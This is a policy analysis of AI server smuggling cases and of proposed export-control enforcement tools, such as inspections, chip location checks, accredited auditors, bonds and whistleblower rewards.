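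A rough calculation is enough to check the officials' figure. At $500,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 servers, which draw 70 MW at 14 kW each. Cooling and electrical losses bring the total to between 84 and 105 MW. At the roughly $281,000 each that Greg Lui allegedly paid for older H100 servers, the same money buys about 8,900. Those draw about 10 kW each, or between 107 and 133 MW in total with cooling and electrical losses. These estimates assume that OBON meant to run all the servers at once, but even the three weeks of shipments in spring 2025 would have needed about 14 MW before cooling.

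Nvidia rejects the argument. A spokesperson said the United States stands to gain when a young company in a friendly country plans to expand, and should not treat such plans as a warning sign. The company argues that a start-up can borrow against its servers, which helps it to obtain data centre space, so a young company may reasonably order them before it has the space. It added that American companies follow existing law rather than the rules critics would prefer.

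That is a fair defence of accepting an order, since buyers often wait months for delivery and can build while they wait. It is much weaker once the servers have arrived and need electricity. Timing gives Nvidia a better legal argument. Before November 2026, sales to Thailand needed no licence based on destination, and BIS did not publish its red flag about data centres that cannot confirm their power and space until May 2025, when the spring surge was ending. But an implausible order could still have been a warning sign under the older general guidance. Supermicro, as the seller, also had more reason than Nvidia to ask where the machines were running.

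### Supermicro's investigation and the state of the case

Supermicro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim of the scheme. Liaw resigned from the board, and the company cut ties with all three accused and appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its independent directors opened an investigation in spring 2026 with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. They are examining the conduct alleged in the indictment and the wider oversight of the trade compliance programme.

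In May, the chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that nobody at the company was involved except those named in the indictment. By August, Supermicro had dismissed several people after an internal investigation into smuggling to China, and two of its former sales managers were facing charges in Taiwan over a separate order. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the company also said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a director until March.

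Supermicro's record gives outsiders reason to want more than a summary of the findings. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in October 2024, the same month as the first audit of Company-1, and said it could no longer rely on what management told it. Gerut reports that a one-member special committee then found no evidence of fraud. The committee also recommended replacing the chief financial officer, who still held the job in March 2026.

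On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty, but Chang had still not appeared in court by October.

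Liaw's trial is due in March 2027. The court postponed it after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The subpoena could produce documents useful to the defence.

The Justice Department is also investigating smuggling allegations that involve Supermicro, according to *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was investigating Supermicro too, and complained of limited cooperation. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

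### How much BIS can inspect

BIS calls its own inspections *end-use checks*. It makes some before it grants a licence and others after delivery, as with the December 2025 visit to Company-1. In the past, BIS has completed on the order of 1,000 checks a year across every kind of product it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so AI servers can account for only a fraction of them.

Avellar and Grunewald attribute the agency's difficulties with verification mainly to a lack of money and old computer systems. They doubt that the $450 million the White House has requested for the agency for 2027 would fully close the gap, even if Congress approved it.

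Routine inspections would quickly use up the available checks. Company-1 made $2.5 billion of purchases in two years, so inspecting it after every $50 million of deliveries would have taken 50 visits. That is about 25 a year, or 2.5% of 1,000 annual checks, for one customer. BIS can inspect the most worrying sites, and its inspectors have a threat that a vendor's do not, because lying to a federal officer is a crime. But the companies that sell the servers have to do most of the routine inspections. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could make these inspections a condition of export, which has become easier in Thailand and the four other countries where sales now need a licence.

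### Who should choose the inspector

Neither the buyer nor anyone whose pay depends on the sale should choose the inspector. That excludes the vendor's sales staff and, in an indirect sale, the distributor and the reseller, who often offer to arrange the visit because they know the site. In the Taiwan case, honest staff attended the visit, but an insider who allegedly knew the truth went with them and reported the result.

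The best person inside a vendor to oversee inspections is probably the head of trade compliance, reporting to the independent directors. At Supermicro, a compliance chief who reported to senior management would have been reporting to Liaw's colleagues. The compliance head should pick each inspector at random from a pool and change inspectors between visits, and the inspectors should pay for their own meals and entertainment. The compliance head should also have to approve the release of any hold in writing and give reasons. If BIS sets up an accreditation scheme, an independent accredited auditor would be further removed from the vendor's commercial interests.

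Visits should be unannounced where possible. The relabelling before the December inspection took time, and a team that arrived without warning might have found the dummies with the wrong stickers or none. But a smuggler can leave finished dummies in the warehouse permanently, so inspectors would still have to switch machines on.

Requesting documents before a visit, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, can warn the buyer that inspectors are coming. A vendor can avoid this by requiring the buyer to update its inventory and staff list every month, whether or not a visit is due. Data centres also have good reasons to refuse strangers, so the sales contract can provide for a pool of inspectors to be registered with the site in advance and give them the right to enter at a few hours' notice.

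Annual visits would be too infrequent. Supermicro first audited Company-1 about ten months before the August 2025 review, and the $510 million of servers shipped during three weeks in between. Visits tied to deliveries would have come sooner. One visit for every $50 million shipped would have meant ten visits in those three weeks. That is hardly practical, so the vendor would have had to slow its shipments, as its compliance staff had tried to make it do in April. The simplest rule is to ship the next lot only after an inspector has found the previous one working.

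Each visit should also retest some of the servers that passed earlier inspections. Otherwise, a buyer could keep only the newest batch on site and sell the older ones.

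## Tracing the hardware after the sale, and using outside auditors

A vendor may not know where to send an inspector after a distributor has sold a server to a reseller and the reseller has sold it again. The vendor then has to trace the hardware by checking its paperwork, asking whoever holds it to send a piece back, or timing a signal to the chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks "low" in effectiveness and the other two methods "high".

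| Method | Who could run it | Cost | Main weakness | After several resales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing papers | Vendor, outside auditor or BIS | Staff time | Forged or missing papers | Weaker with every sale |
| Return requests | BIS or an accredited auditor, with embassy staff | Couriers, secure storage, trained staff | Forged chips; no register of holders | Works if somebody knows the current holder |
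| Location checks | Chip maker, with BIS | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | No reply from a chip that is offline | Works if the last owner connects the chip |

### Following the serial numbers

To trace a sale on paper, the auditor picks serial numbers at random from the vendor's shipping records. They compare the sales documents, as in an audit of a distributor's files, then check them against the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the receiving warehouse's intake log. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

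The vendor has its own invoice to the distributor, but the later records belong to companies that may have no obligation to the vendor. If each of three successive companies hands over its records 80% of the time, the auditor gets a complete chain for only about half of the machines. Avellar and Grunewald leave indirect sales out of their version of the method, partly because the original seller is seldom liable for them and partly because obtaining a foreign reseller's records may require help from that country's government. They would use the method mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. A vendor can trace its goods further if its contracts include the right to audit resellers.

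Tracing hardware back to its first buyer is easier than following it forward from the sale. After Bloomberg found restricted servers at a Shanghai data centre, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A vendor with good records can do this for any machine with a legible serial number, however many resellers have handled it. But the vendor learns only who the first buyer was, and only after the hardware has reached China.

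### Asking for a chip back

In a random return request, BIS picks a few serial numbers and tells the holder to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, using an established courier. Staff there check the chips and send them back. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time, and missing it leads to an investigation or a site visit.

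Data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100 and H100 chips a year, so a few extra removals would not add much work. BIS could also lend the holder a spare. Embassies would have more work, because they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a forged chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

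The Taiwan order shows how few requests it can take. Prosecutors say that 74 of the 130 servers reached China, which left 56. If BIS had asked for one chip from each of three servers chosen at random, the chance that all three servers were still in Taiwan would have been:

56/130 × 55/129 × 54/128 ≈ 0.08

The requests would therefore have exposed the loss about 92% of the time. A single request would have been enough in early March, when every server delivered by then was allegedly gone.

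This assumes that the holder cannot fake a serial number. If a forged chip fooled the embassy half of the time, the three requests would detect the loss only 63% of the time, and if forgeries always worked, the requests would never detect it. Attestation would catch most forgeries. Small losses are harder to detect. If five of 130 servers were missing, three requests would detect the loss 11% of the time, and BIS would need 58 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it.

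To locate a chip, BIS also has to know whom to ask. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips and their owners, but they doubt that all re-exporters and governments would cooperate. Without a register, BIS could send its request to the distributor. A distributor that cannot locate a chip within two days probably does not know enough about its resellers' customers.

### Timing a chip's reply

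A location check uses the same built-in key as attestation. A *landmark server* at a known address sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Grunewald's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, in Transformer, gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. A fast reply to a nearby landmark shows that the chip is not much further away.

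Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Taipei, where there is also a landmark server. Shenzhen is about 800 km away, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to Shenzhen takes at least 8 milliseconds. A signed reply after 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A reply after 20 milliseconds proves much less, because a slow or indirect network route could delay a reply from Taipei by that much.

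The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports mandatory location checks, puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles and says this is enough to identify the country almost perfectly. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At either accuracy, a check could detect that a server had moved from Bangkok to Beijing, but not from a data centre to a warehouse across town. Location checks also cannot show who is using the chip.

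The cost estimates in the table come from Avellar and Grunewald, who draw on *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Even $12.5 million is about 17 minutes of Nvidia's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

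A well-resourced operator may be able to distort the delays or take over a landmark server. A simpler problem is that a chip has to be switched on and connected, so it can't be located in transit or in storage. The servers in Taiwan would have appeared only as machines that had never come online. That would be a useful warning if the sales contract set a deadline for connecting them, but without one the buyer could say they were in storage.

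### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. A small program on each server sends data about its GPUs to a cloud service, which can also check cryptographically that the chips are genuine. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that customers could use it to verify their hardware's location for BIS audits.

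Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date or list of chips, and did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit. Nvidia also has not disclosed a penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Converge Digest reports that the cryptographic check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It therefore does not work on the H100 or H200, which feature in several of the American prosecutions.

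The requirement also covers only some buyers. Company-1, the Southeast Asian customer in the Supermicro case, looked like a cloud company, so it might have had to install the tool. Flying Tiger traded in servers, so it might not have had to, even though the B300 is a Blackwell chip. A similar requirement for every server sold through a distributor would close this gap, but Nvidia has not announced one.

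The Chip Security Act would make voluntary checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it is not yet law. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably pass with it.

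The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so the requirement would still apply when chips pass through resellers. The department can choose the mechanism, such as location checks or a periodic audit or inventory at the end user's site. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed a US-headquartered company to certify that it still controlled its chips. Certification would suit an American cloud company with a data centre abroad, but not a Malaysian firm that had bought from a reseller.

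In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, as Sun allegedly did before the visits to Company-1.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement later in March makes the objection hard to sustain for newer chips.

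Foreign customers may have a stronger complaint. Dataquest India's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make American chips look as if Washington controlled them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points out that the bill rules out being read as requiring kill switches or geofencing. That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but a buyer may still dislike having to report its location to a foreign government.

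### Auditors accredited by BIS

Someone still has to investigate a missed return request or a suspicious delay, and BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that importers of AI chips hire private auditors accredited by BIS. The auditors would visit sites at random and report signs of diversion. BIS would approve the auditors' plans and could penalise auditors that did not carry them out. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation.

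One estimate is that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The estimated cost is about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the price of the chips. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if the inspector has to travel far. At $20,000 per inspection, the total would be about $17 million a year, still only 0.03% of the price.

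The estimate depends on visiting sites with more chips more often. If visits were proportional to chip count, a buyer with 1,040 chips, as in the Taiwan order, would have only a 35% chance of a visit within six months. Distributors and resellers mostly serve buyers of this size or smaller. The plan would therefore need a minimum visiting rate for small sites, which would be expensive for some lawful buyers. A university that bought two servers for $1 million would pay 4% of the purchase price each year for two $20,000 visits. Video checks or return requests would be more reasonable for such buyers.

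BIS would have to supervise the auditors, which Aarne and Grunewald estimate would take 6 to 14 full-time staff. Money may not be the only difficulty, because Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, reports that a Commerce Department audit found BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations.

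### Whether an auditor paid by the buyer can be trusted

An importer that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. BIS would then be relying on the auditor much as vendors rely on a distributor that is paid only if the sale goes through. The auditor's conflict of interest is somewhat weaker, because its fee is small and doesn't depend on one order, but it still wants the importer to hire it again the next year.

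The best evidence on outside auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

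Compulsory audits can also attract weak auditors. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff met the extra demand, which came from smaller companies with little reason to want an audit. Small importers of AI servers would probably also look for the cheapest accredited auditor.

Outside auditors are not always better than a company's own staff. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied factory audits for a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside auditors did. But the brand was buying from the factories it audited, whereas a server maker audits companies that pay it, so its own auditors have more reason to be lenient.

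The Gujarat results suggest a fairly simple change to Aarne and Grunewald's plan, though neither version has yet been tested against a determined smuggler. Importers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, BIS would assign the auditor, and a second auditor would repeat some of the visits without notice. A penalty for failing to follow the approved plan would not be enough alone, because an auditor can make every scheduled visit and still avoid looking closely.

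### Audits of sellers' customer checks

Auditors can also examine the seller. Avellar and Grunewald propose independent reviews of whether exporters carried out their KYC checks, triggered when a customer buys more than a set number of chips in a year. A distributor that never asked about its resellers' customers would have nothing to show the auditor, so it could no longer benefit from not asking.

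The strongest objection to auditing customer files is that a complete file can describe an invented customer. Flying Tiger's file would have contained an end-user declaration, an approval and a record of a successful site visit. Carlson and Huneke advise auditors to ask who supplied each document and what pressure that person was under. In Taiwan, those questions would have led auditors to the sales staff.

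Exporters could also fail to report that a customer had crossed the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS find missing reports by comparing those it receives with licences and shipping records. This would work less well for a resale within Taiwan, because such a sale may produce neither a US licence nor a US export filing.

A sales threshold for audits would exempt resellers that sell only a few chips, but it would encourage smugglers to split orders among them. Small resellers above the threshold could buy a report from an accredited screening platform, which would probably cost less than a full audit. Lawful buyers would mainly need to provide more documents.

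### Bonds

Many small resellers have too little money for a fine to deter them. A *surety bond* is meant to solve this by having an insurer promise to pay a fixed sum if the reseller diverts the goods. The insurer can then claim the money back from the reseller, so it has its own reason to check the reseller's owners, assets and customers. US customs already requires importers to post bonds guaranteeing that they pay their duties.

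The bond has to be very large to deter smuggling by itself. Suppose a smuggler makes $500,000 on each server and keeps it even after being caught. If the authorities detect a quarter of diversions, which is Epoch AI's middle estimate, the bond has to exceed $2 million per server, about four times the price. If location checks raised detection to 90%, a bond of about $556,000 would be enough. Bonds are much more practical when the hardware can be traced reliably.

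Insurers might refuse to offer the bonds, or charge a lot for them, because nobody knows how often resellers divert servers. They would also ask for collateral, which an honest five-person reseller may not have. The reseller could instead arrange the sale for a commission and let a larger distributor post the bond. The distributor would have its own money at risk, so it would have good reason to ask about the customer. Buyers abroad would probably pay the premium through higher prices.

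### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees often know about things that auditors cannot see. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any penalty resulting from their information and protect them against retaliation. The bill copies a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that has paid out more than $2.2 billion (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*).

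The reward could exceed what a smuggler would offer. The 74 servers that allegedly left Taiwan were worth about $37 million. A fine of twice that amount would bring a reward of between $7.4 million and $22 million, compared with the five-figure bonuses that Supermicro's two sales managers received.

Grunewald's most serious concern is that the penalty may be impossible to collect. Many of the smugglers' resellers are small firms in places like Singapore and Malaysia, with no American assets and too little money to pay. But Grunewald argues that many violations involve companies with a large American presence, including server makers, and that foreign firms often depend on the US financial system. That helps less when the server maker is a victim of its own staff, because there may be no rich violator to fine. A fixed reward for any tip that helps recover servers would partly solve this, although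 BIS would need another source of money for it.

Employees might also make false reports or go to BIS without telling their employer. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, bars people who file frivolous reports, and rewards those who first report internally. Grunewald considers staged violations unlikely, because the fine on the conspirators would exceed the reward. The programme would cost honest resellers and buyers very little unless someone wrongly accused them.

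### Selling only to approved operators

The most restrictive proposal is to sell AI servers only to a short list of approved data centre operators, which would rent computing power to everyone else. An approved operator that broke the rules would risk losing years of future supply, and BIS could inspect a few dozen companies much more often than it could inspect thousands.

Barath Harithas, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggested a looser version in 2024, described in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says*. Under his proposal, chip sellers and shipping companies would have to pass a test to be certified, and could lose their certificates. Each consignment would have a digital waybill, and shippers would report to BIS every month any goods that had not arrived within two to four weeks.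 Distributors and resellers would receive a small share of each waybill fee, giving them a financial incentive to follow the rules.

An approved company can also divert the goods. Nvidia had approved both Flying Tiger and Megaspeed. A short list of approved operators makes a careless approval more harmful, because each operator can order far more. Frequent inspections could address much of this problem, since there would be few sites to visit, but they would have to continue after approval.

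Under a strict list, small resellers would lose the AI server business unless an approved operator hired them for installation or support. A start-up in Jakarta could still rent computing power, but a hospital that had to keep patient data on its own machines might have nowhere to buy servers. The milder licence rule of November 2026 already causes some of this friction. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said the company would gladly install Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped those customers get approval.

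Sellers may also respond to stricter duties by avoiding whole countries. *No blood in my mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2025) studied US rules that made companies investigate whether their minerals came from conflict areas in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Exports of those minerals from the targeted countries fell by 76%, and a quarter of that fall was trade rerouted through opaque territories into the same supply chains. These findings may not apply to AI servers, but lawful buyers in Malaysia have some reason to worry. Lowyat.NET reported that, after the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Tracking tools could let sellers keep supplying customers there who are willing to show where their servers are.
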